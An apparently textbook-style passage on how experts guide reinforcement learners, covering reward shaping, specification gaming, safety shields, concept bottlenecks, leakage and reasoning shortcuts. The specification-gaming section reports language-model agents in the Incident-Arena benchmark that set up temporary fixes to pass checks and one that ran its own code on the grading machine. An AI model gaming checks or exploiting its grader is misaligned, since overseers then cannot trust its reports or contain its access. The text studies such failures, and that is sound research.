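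The failure comes from comparing rewards with the starting estimates. If the estimates start at −1, even a poor move turns out better than estimated, so the agent repeats whichever move it happened to try first. Starting at 1 makes every move turn out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all many times. Müller and Kudenko show how to correct for this by adding a constant to the potential everywhere except where the task ends.

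Training programs often cut off an attempt after a fixed number of steps, and the potential must also be zero at that point or the guarantee no longer holds. In one of Müller and Kudenko's experiments, the corrected potentials were large negative numbers, so jumping to zero at the cut-off gave the agent a large reward. In some runs the agent found the goal very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had run out of time, and never learned the task in the 250,000 steps available.

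An incomplete potential can still be useful. For a task in which a cart must balance a pole, Müller and Kudenko based the potential only on the pole's angle and ignored the rule that the cart must stay on its track. With a suitable constant, agents learned faster and reached a better policy than an agent without shaping. An expert can therefore give the advice that is easy to state and let the agent learn the rest through practice, as long as somebody checks how the numbers interact with the learning program.

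### When the original reward is wrong

The theorem guarantees that a safe shaping reward preserves the best policy for the main reward, even if the main reward is badly chosen. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The circling bicycle is an example caused by the shaping reward. More often the fault is in the main reward, and a safe shaping reward will then help the agent find the wrong behaviour sooner.

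*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) demonstrates this with a cleaning robot on a 5-by-5 grid that has four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt raises the reward as much as cleaning it up. Osei also adds a potential-based shaping reward that leads the robot towards the nearest dirt and, once it is carrying some, towards the bin.

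After 500 practice runs, the robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor without putting any dirt in the bin. It had used the rug twice. The shaping reward guided the robot towards the bin, but the reward's influence cancelled out over the run, as expected from the theorem. Delivering dirt to the bin also earned no extra sensor points.

Osei then subtracted points whenever the robot covered dirt or finished a run still carrying some, and added examples of proper cleaning. The new robot never used the rug and delivered two of the four patches. Its sensor score was again 23, so that score alone would not have distinguished the two robots. The penalty worked because Osei had designed the loophole and knew both ways of exploiting it, whereas an expert correcting a real system has to notice the exploit first.

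Agents also find loopholes that nobody planted. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them new and told by the scientists involved. They distinguish agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that break a restriction the developers thought the environment imposed.

*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests how reliably language-model agents repair faults in computer systems, has a recent example of each. Some agents deliberately set up a temporary recovery that would pass the checks, although the task called for a lasting repair. In an earlier version of one task, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine.

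An expert who finds a loophole in a reward will usually want to add another term to it. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, each added term also gives the agent something new to exploit. This also applies when researchers build rewards from named concepts in Atari games or from written rubrics for language models.

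### Shields

A penalty discourages an action, but the agent may still take it while learning. If an expert can state exactly what must never happen, a shield can block the actions that would lead to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build a shield from a rule and a rough model of the environment.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn how to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to protect the valve, each setting has to last at least three seconds. In the notation of the planning rules above, part of the rule about the valve is:

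□ [ (open ∧ ○ closed) → (○○ closed ∧ ○○○ closed) ]

Whenever the valve is open at one moment and closed one second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds after that first moment. A similar rule covers opening the valve.

The model leaves out the heater and everything else that doesn't affect these rules. It contains only the limits on the flow of water: between 1 and 2 litres a second come in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second goes out. The shield then works as follows:

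1. Before training, a program treats the rule and the model as a game between the agent and the environment. The environment may do anything the model allows. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
2. The program finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule for ever, however unfavourably the environment behaves.
3. While the agent is running, the shield checks each action and blocks any that could lead out of this set of states.

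Because the shield looks ahead in this way, it can prevent unsafe actions rather than only warn about them. It stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since up to three could drain away after the valve closes. Between these levels the agent is free to experiment.

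A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. Engineers can add the second kind of shield to a trained agent, but they have to leave it on permanently, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In a driving task, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In two grid worlds, only the unshielded agents broke the safety rules. In one of these, an agent given a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield never reached the highest reward. In a water tank task, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shield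 prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface, without affecting the score.

These results depend on the model covering everything the real environment might do that matters to the rule. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses three litres a second, the guarantee no longer holds, because the model didn't include that possibility and the program never computed how to stay safe if it happened. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this dependence on a model as unavoidable, since nobody can say which actions are unsafe without some knowledge of what they lead to. The researchers had an exact model of the grid worlds.

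The guarantee also assumes that the shield receives correct information about the current state. The shield receives only labels for the tank's level, such as "more than 99 litres", so a faulty gauge would make it apply a rule meant for a different level. The *Seaquest* experiment avoided this problem by giving the shield the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's internal data, while the learning agent received only the screen image.

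In a hospital, the porter's rule might be that the robot never enters a doorway with a person in it, and a camera would have to detect the person. If the camera missed one person in a thousand and the robot met 200 people in doorways each day, the shield would wrongly let the robot enter about once every five days, even though its logic was flawless.

### Coaching a football goalkeeper

Experts can also influence a learner by choosing what it practises. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) did this at the games company Electronic Arts, training an agent to position the goalkeeper in *EA SPORTS FC 25*. The game's existing hand-written goalkeeper behaved unrealistically and was hard to maintain.

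A professional goalkeeper helped the team define practice situations like those in real training, and the team based the reward on how the professional would act in them. The agent earned points for saves and for staying near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal, and lost points for unnecessary movement. Early versions without such guidance could beat the hand-written goalkeeper, but they moved jerkily, because the simulated player never tires and can save more shots by moving constantly. No human goalkeeper could play like that, and the team decided smooth movement mattered more than a few extra saves.

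Training started with 11 situations, such as a slow ball or a single attacker, and grew to 25, including full seven-a-side play. Professional goalkeepers and the studio's testers then looked for faults, and the team corrected them in a loop:

1. The experts find a situation that the agent handles badly, and the team turns it into a new practice scenario.
2. The team trains a new neural network, with new practice only in that scenario.
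3. Half of the data in each training step comes from the new practice and half from the stored experience of earlier agents.
4. The team adds the new experience to the store and moves on to the next fault.

The old data is meant to keep the agent from forgetting everything else while it practises one situation. When the researchers drew at random from a combined store, without fixing the proportions, the agent did worse after the same amount of training. Each correction took three to six hours, compared with 18 to 24 hours for the original training.

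The team picked three especially difficult faults and corrected them one after another. The table shows how often each version of the agent succeeded.

| Situation | Original agent | After correcting fault 1 | After correcting fault 2 | After correcting fault 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final stage of the original training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Fault 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
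| Fault 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Fault 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| Average | 33.0% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 55.2% |

Every correction helped with the fault it targeted, and the agent kept nearly all of its original skill. But correcting the first fault eliminated what little success the agent had with the second. Correcting the third raised the success rate in that situation by 14 points but lowered it by 11 in the second. Sestini and colleagues say 14 per cent is close to the best anyone could expect in the third situation. The average still went up slightly, but it counts all four rows equally, regardless of how often each situation comes up in a match. Each of the large gains also came in the scenario the agent had just practised, so the table doesn't show whether a correction would carry over to similar attacks.

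Before any of these corrections, the agent had saved 73.5 per cent of shots in an independent test of 2,000 shots, against 65.6 per cent for the hand-written goalkeeper. An experienced player then played 400 short games without knowing which goalkeeper was in goal. The agent saved 54.1 per cent of shots and the hand-written goalkeeper 48.3 per cent, but with one player and so few games, the difference could be chance. But the player found the agent's movement much more realistic, and the studio has since used the method in a released game.

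The team also kept a set of 344 tests, each with a starting position and a condition that an expert expected the goalkeeper to meet, such as moving towards the right post. Testers added a test whenever they found a fault. The agent passed 91.5 per cent and the hand-written goalkeeper 94 per cent, though most of the tests dated from the development of the hand-written one. Like the cornerstone cases in ripple-down rules, the tests record what the agent should still be able to do after a change. A new exception in ripple-down rules can't alter the answer to a stored case, but retraining can alter how the goalkeeper plays anywhere on the pitch, so the team can only use the tests to find any damage afterwards.

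## Named concepts that an expert can inspect and edit

The goalkeeper's skill was spread across the numbers inside a neural network. Those numbers have no names, so a coach can't find the one that means "unmarked attacker" and change it. A concept bottleneck is a layer whose numbers stand for named concepts, and all information must pass through it before the model decides.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its modern form, reviving an idea that researchers had applied to faces and animals in 2009. The model's first part, *g*, turns an input *x*, such as an X-ray, into concept values *c*. Its second part, *f*, turns those values into a decision *y*, so *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

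Suppose the hospital robot uses two concepts to decide whether to enter the radiology corridor. From the camera image and the delivery order, *g* gives each concept a value between 0 and 1, and *f* combines them:

score = 2 − 4 × "congested corridor" + "urgent sample"

The robot enters the corridor if the score is above zero. One afternoon a row of trolleys is visible through a glass door, and *g* returns 0.8 for "congested corridor" and 0.3 for "urgent sample". The score is 2 − 3.2 + 0.3 = −0.9, so the robot takes the long way round. The head porter can see that the corridor itself is empty and changes the 0.8 to 0. The score rises to 2.3 and the robot goes in.

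Researchers call such a correction an intervention. It fixes one decision but doesn't change *g* or *f*, so the robot will make the same mistake again unless somebody retrains *g*.

Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the right decision. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In independent training, *g* learns to recognise the concepts, and *f* learns separately from their true values. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from the values *g* produces, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a single total:

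decision error + λ × concept error

With a small λ, training will sacrifice accurate concepts for better decisions.

### Correcting X-rays and bird photographs

Koh and colleagues used two datasets. One had 36,369 knee X-rays to be graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.42 grades with sequential or joint training and 0.44 for an ordinary neural network. On the birds, the bottleneck models misidentified 20 per cent of the photographs with joint training and 24 per cent with the other two methods, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

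To test interventions, a program standing in for a radiologist replaced the model's concept values with the correct ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on the X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best when the program corrected all ten, as expected, since its *f* had learned from true values. But a jointly trained model with a λ of 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true values, evidently because its own concept values didn't match the concepts they were named after.

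*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a newer version of this test, using a written caption as the bottleneck. Adding one correct concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. However, the program chose which concept to add by using the right answer, which a real user doesn't have.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with real users. The 705 participants, recruited online, judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The model used six concepts for each task and got about 80 per cent of the items right. The table shows how often participants were right.

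| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which participants could edit | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant, and about a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did. Those who did edit in the sparrow task were right 86 per cent of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the model's answer. In the email task, excluding the people who never edited did not change the result. People who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but motivation would probably have helped them with emails too.

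Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing works best when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to identify. Anyone can check whether a sparrow has a striped chest, but people disagree about whether an email conveys "time pressure", just as doctors using MYCIN could disagree about whether an earlier dose was "adequate". Even with the sparrows, participants changed only 33 per cent of the wrong concept values, and they also changed 5 per cent of the right ones.

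### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

An agent that plays a game needs concepts about how objects relate to each other, such as the distance between a paddle and a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents with such concepts for nine Atari games. Their SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) choose an action in three steps:

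1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, size and colour.
2. A set of fixed formulas calculates relations from these properties, such as distances and speeds.
3. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests, uses the relations to choose an action.

A small neural network first learns to play by reinforcement learning, and another program then copies its behaviour into a decision tree. A person can follow the tests that led to any move. In one *Skiing* position, for example, the agent steers right because the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

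In *Pong*, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. A SCoBot's decision tree showed that it chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Ordinary neural-network agents play the game well, and maps of which parts of the screen influenced their decisions had looked sensible because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

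This worked because the computer opponent follows the ball with a small delay. The researchers measured a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary agents dropped to the level of random play. The maps had correctly shown that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they couldn't show how the agent was using it.

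The researchers fixed this fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. The new agent averaged 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Rewarding agents for keeping the paddle level with the ball also stopped them from relying on the opponent. This reward helped beginner agents score a point about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

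### Rewards built from concepts

An expert can write shaping rewards using the distances and speeds that a SCoBot already calculates. Delfosse and colleagues did this in *Kangaroo*, where a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there. The researchers added a reward for following the route to the joey, which meant moving up and, depending on the floor, left or right. Agents trained with this reward completed the level every time in the test.

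In *Skiing*, the agent loses points as time passes and receives its reward for skiing between pairs of flags only at the end. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, much as the bicycle agent had learned to ride in circles. Adding a reward for downhill speed fixed this.

The table shows average scores in five of the nine games. "Guided" means that the researchers removed concepts they considered unnecessary and, in some games, added rewards.

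| Game | Guided SCoBot | Unguided SCoBot | Ordinary neural network | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Boxing | 69.0 | 97.1 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

Guidance made the biggest difference in *Skiing*, where the other agents did worse than random play and the guided agent got about 83 per cent of the way from random play to the human score. In *Boxing*, the guided agent did worse than the unguided one. The researchers had removed the boxers' past positions and speeds from the guided agent's concepts, and the agent may have needed them to tell which way its opponent was moving.

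The study shows what an expert could do with readable concepts, but the researchers acted as the expert. They knew both how the games worked and how the agents learned. A keen *Pong* player who didn't know how the agents learned might not have understood the tree or thought to check it by hiding the opponent. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls studies with people the most pressing need in research on concept bottlenecks for reinforcement learning.

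The study also hardly tested whether an agent can recognise its concepts. The object extractor read almost perfect positions from the game's memory, so the agents didn't have to work out which object was the ball. In one experiment, the researchers made the extractor miss objects 5 per cent of the time and randomly shifted the positions by a few pixels. Neural-network versions of the agents learned about as well as before in every game except *Kangaroo*. But random errors are easier to cope with than consistent ones, such as always labelling a certain trolley as a wall. The agents also had no way to represent the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man*, a concept that isn't an object.

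### When a concept carries more than its name

Suppose the lift at the far end of the radiology corridor is sometimes out of order, and the robot has no concept for that. Joint training rewards *g* for anything that improves the decision, so *g* may start to put information about the lift into the value for "congested corridor". The trained model, leaving urgency aside, might work like this:

score = 1 − 4 × "congested corridor"

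| Situation | "Congested corridor" | Score | Robot enters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor, lift working | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Empty corridor, lift out of order | 0.4 | −0.6 | No |
| Congested corridor | 0.9 | −2.6 | No |

If values above 0.5 count as congested, *g* classifies all three cases correctly. But a porter who sees a value of 0.4 for an empty corridor would naturally correct it to 0, which raises the score to 1 and sends the robot to a broken lift.

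This problem, in which a concept's value carries information that its name doesn't cover, is called leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to include clues about spread in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value could then change the recommended treatment for reasons unrelated to the tumour's aggressiveness.

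In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found strong signs of leakage in models trained on the knee X-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared each with a model given that concept's true value. The table shows the typical error, in grades, with the lowest and highest results across the ten concepts.

| Source of the concept values | One concept | All ten concepts |
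|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a model using one concept performed almost as well as a model using ten, and much better than one given the true value of that concept. The jointly trained model's number for the concept must have included other information about the X-ray.

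The last column also shows that most of the independently trained model's error comes from recognising the concepts rather than from working out the grade once they are known. Its error is 0.44, but this falls to 0.16 when the same *f* is given the true concept values.

Margeloiu and colleagues also checked which parts of the bird photographs affected each concept. The value for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the value for "leg colour" didn't seem to depend on the legs, even with independent training. Their methods may be unreliable, but every photograph of a species had the same concept labels, so a model could get the leg colour right by recognising the species from its head.

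Training *g* separately doesn't prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two values. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false. The second network should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

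This happens because *g* returns a probability instead of a plain yes or no. A 9 may look a little more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher probability. These small differences carry information about the digit's shape, and the second network learned to use them.

### Detecting and reducing leakage

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model less accurate, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. Researchers have therefore developed separate tests for it. Parisini and colleagues measure how much more a concept's predicted value reveals about the decision than its true value does:

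leakage = *I*(predicted concept; decision) − *I*(true concept; decision)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A similar score measures how much the concepts reveal about each other. These scores were better than earlier measures at predicting how models would respond to interventions. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another information-based measure, but they tested it mainly on synthetic data.

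A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the decision, and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image, so its concepts didn't have to carry extra information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test for leakage. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels contain no information about the image or the right answer, and then retrain the model. If it still predicts the answer well, the information must be getting through some other way. Their own model showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" model, which gets its concepts without human labelling, leaked strongly.

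The simplest repair is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches *f*. In the broken lift example, both 0.1 and 0.4 would become 0, which would remove the information about the lift. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding isn't a complete solution, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image. In their experiments, giving the model spare, unnamed concepts to hold the extra information also fell short, as did training it to keep the concept values uncorrelated. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training of *g*, which ensures that each value contains information about its concept but doesn't keep other information out. It proposes adding a training term that penalises the extra information.

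All these repairs can make decisions less accurate. Without leakage, the robot in the example can't take the broken lift into account at all.

### Concepts missing from the list

Mahinpei and colleagues tested what happens when the list of concepts is incomplete. Their synthetic task had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the right answer was yes if at least two of them were true. Two of the concepts aren't enough to determine the answer when exactly one of them is true. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. A network that received the true values of two concepts scored 0.875, the best possible with only that information. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts scored 0.999, because its values for those concepts also encoded the third.

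*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that lists are usually incomplete in practice, because experts can't foresee every concept a task will need and labelling is expensive. It concludes that some leakage is necessary, since removing all of it would make models too inaccurate to use. The paper proposes allowing leakage but training the model to make good decisions when an expert has set every listed concept to its true value. In the robot example, the model would have to keep the information about the lift when the porter corrected the value for congestion.

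This would make corrections safer, but the porter still couldn't see that the lift was affecting the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such a model can't fully explain its decisions, but replies that a model without leakage can't either if its list of concepts is incomplete. Koh and colleagues had suggested a direct connection from the input to the decision for information the concepts don't cover. That has a similar drawback, because the connection may also carry information about a concept the expert has just corrected.

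If somebody can identify the missing concept, adding it to the list is a better solution. Leakage can help them find it. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing a model's decisions before and after rounding its concept values. If rounding makes the decisions much worse, the list may need changing, and an expert can look at the cases that went wrong.

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate part of this work for agents. They count a concept as relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that call for different actions. "Lift working" is relevant to the robot because, without it, two corridors that need different decisions would look identical. Their program starts with a trained agent and a long list of candidate concepts. It compares the agent's Q-values (its estimates of future reward) in different situations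 and picks the concepts that best separate situations with different Q-values.

If ε is the largest difference in Q-values between two situations that the chosen concepts don't distinguish, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in long-run reward. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 20,000ε, so the formula is more useful for comparing sets of concepts than for predicting an agent's score.

The experiments show that an agent must have the right concepts and recognise them accurately. In a task where a cart balances a pole, agents with only two concepts scored at most 38 out of 100. Agents with three concepts, recognised with 95 per cent accuracy, scored 77. When accuracy was 85 per cent, no agent scored above 43. Agents with concepts chosen by this method also scored highest in tests where a program corrected a random half of the concept values.

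The program can only choose from the candidates it receives, so somebody has to think of "lift working". Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, interviewed data scientists about how they get such lists from experts. One said the expert was available for barely an hour a week. They built a tool, Ziva, that groups a large collection of texts by similarity and picks the most typical text from each group. The expert sorts these examples by topic and names the concepts. This saves time, but an expert who sees only typical cases may never be reminded of the unusual ones. A 17-year-old with the symptoms of lung cancer would probably not be among the examples, so "age" might not make the list.

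## When the rules are obeyed but the concepts are wrong

An expert can name a concept in seconds, but a concept bottleneck also needs thousands of examples labelled with that concept. Some systems, called neuro-symbolic predictors, avoid this labelling by training the network through the expert's rules. The network gives each named concept a value, the rules turn those values into an answer and stay fixed, and training corrects the network only when the answer is wrong.

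Training of this kind never checks grounding, that is, whether each concept's name refers to the right things. Its users hope that only correctly grounded concepts will lead to correct answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when wrongly grounded concepts lead to correct answers too. A model has learned a reasoning shortcut if it obeys the expert's rules and answers correctly while giving the concepts the wrong meaning. This goes further than leakage, because the concept's value may refer to something else entirely.

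### A pedestrian labelled as a red light

Their main example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The network estimates a probability for each concept. If it treats the two as independent, the rule gives:

P(stop) = 1 − [1 − P(pedestrian)] × [1 − P(red light)]

Suppose a training photograph shows a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light, and the right answer is to stop. An untrained network gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, so P(stop) is 0.75. Training pushes P(stop) towards 1, which it can do by raising either probability. If it happens to raise the probability of "red light", the network starts to label pedestrians as red lights. The car will still stop whenever it should, so no test of its driving will show the mistake.

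The mistake becomes dangerous if somebody reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency.

| Scene | What the network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, empty road | Red light | Stops | Goes |
| Green light, pedestrian on the road | Red light | Stops | Goes |
| Green light, empty road | Neither | Goes | Goes |

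A developer who asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian will get "red light" as the reason, and may notice the mistake by looking at the picture. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the proof would cover only what the network labels as a pedestrian. Reading the car's rules won't help either. They look right because an expert wrote them, whereas the *Pong* agent's decision tree showed that it was following its opponent.

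### Sixty ways to read four digits

The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses an example small enough to count the shortcuts. A network sees pairs of handwritten digits and has to learn which number each digit stands for, but its only training labels are the sums of the pairs. It reads each image separately and always gives the same digit the same value, from 0 to 9.

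Suppose the only pairs in the training data are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as it reads the 5 as the digit that brings the sum to 9, so there are 10 possibilities for the first pair. There are 6 for the second. This means 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the data, and only one is intended. In one of the others, the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

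More pictures of the same two pairs would leave all 60 assignments possible, but new pairs can rule some out. Suppose the data also include 4 + 3 = 7. If the network reads the 4 as *a*, it has to read the 5 as 9 − *a*, the 3 as 7 − *a* and the 2 as *a* − 2. These all have to be between 0 and 9, so *a* must be from 2 to 7, which leaves 6 assignments. If the data include 4 + 4 = 8 as well, *a* must be 4, and only the intended assignment is left.

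The rule of addition was complete and correct, and so was every sum in the training data. In some tasks, even data that cover every possible case don't determine what the symbols mean. Suppose every digit is 0 or 1 and the task is to say whether two digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will get all four possible pairs right. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) makes the more general point that a correct answer doesn't establish that the system interpreted the symbols as the user intended.

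### When the rules fix the meaning

The 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues gives a general way of counting shortcuts. Let *g* be the true combination of concepts in a picture, β(*g*) the answer that follows from it under the rules, and α(*g*) the combination that the network reports. The network gets every training answer right if:

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data

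The intended meaning is one α that satisfies this condition, and every other α that does is a reasoning shortcut. The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the kind of network and the training objective.

Rules leave more room for shortcuts when many combinations lead to the same answer. The car can meet four combinations of pedestrian and red light, and three of them mean "stop". For each of these three, a network that looks at the whole image could report any of the three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 labellings always produce the right action. Each new combination in the training data adds a condition the labelling must meet, as 4 + 4 = 8 did.

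The network's design limits which labellings are possible. If one part of the network received only the people and another only the traffic lights, the intended labelling would be the only one left of the 27. But somebody would first have to separate the people from the lights in every picture, which is a large part of the original problem. Changing the training objective can also help. For example, a network that has to redraw each digit from the number it reported can't read both 3 and 5 as 4, though it can still read 3 as 5 and 5 as 3.

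Many shortcuts come from symmetries in the rules. Swapping the two concepts in "pedestrian or red light" never changes the answer, so you can't tell from the answers which is which. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) turns this into a test: if swapping two values in an assignment that fits the rules gives another assignment that fits, the rules don't determine what the concepts mean.

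Passing the test isn't enough, however. Suppose a hospital has early, late and night shifts, and a network has to learn their names using only the rule that late follows early, night follows late, and early follows night. Swapping any two names breaks the rule, but the rule still holds if the network calls the early shift "late", the late shift "night" and the night shift "early".

Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a set of rules allows only one meaning is hard (coNP-complete). A program can quickly confirm that a given alternative fits the rules, but to show that no alternative exists, it may have to rule out a huge number of candidates. A method that is efficient for every set of rules would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. Finding the smallest set of extra rules needed to remove the ambiguity is also hard.

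These results concern the worst case. The researchers' program searches for alternatives and adds rules until none are left. They tested it on eight sets of benchmark problems. An expert can also remove alternatives by labelling examples. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. With the original two sums, two labels are enough to rule out 59 assignments, because identifying the 4 also fixes the 5, and identifying the 3 also fixes the 2.

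When a network reads each item separately, the survey offers a simpler check, taken from work by Wang and colleagues. The expert works out the answer for every pair of identical items (0 and 0, 1 and 1, and so on). If these answers all differ and the training data include all these pairs, a network that gets every answer right must be reading each item correctly. With addition, for example, a network that read 4 as 3 would answer 6 for 4 + 4 instead of 8. Addition passes this check, but asking whether two digits differ fails it, because the answer is "no" for every identical pair.

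Symmetry doesn't account for every shortcut. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that Takemura and colleagues' definition of symmetry applies the same relabelling to every concept, which makes no sense if one concept is a colour and another is a shape. Forcing the definition to fit one benchmark left 91 per cent of its pairs of alternative solutions unexplained. Allowing each concept its own relabelling explained every pair. But across eleven families of rules, this corrected definition left from 0 to 99.9999 per cent of pairs unexplained, depending on the family.

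Multiplication by zero can hide a network's mistakes in reading digits. If one digit is 0, the network can read the other as anything without changing the product. Xu trained networks on digit arithmetic and found 94 cases where the answer was right but the digits were wrong. The product was 0 in every case. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like 0, all such cases occurred at 7 instead. An expert could therefore study the rule to predict where these networks would go wrong.

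### What the experiments found

Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic systems. DeepProbLog uses the rules to calculate each answer's probability, Semantic Loss penalises a network during training for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks convert the rules into formulas that can be partly true. In one test, the training data covered every possible pair of digits, and the researchers kept only networks that almost always added the digits correctly. When a network read both images together, 83 to 100 per cent of these networks had learned a shortcut, such as reporting the two digits in the wrong order, which doesn't change the sum. None had learned a shortcut when the same network read each image separately.

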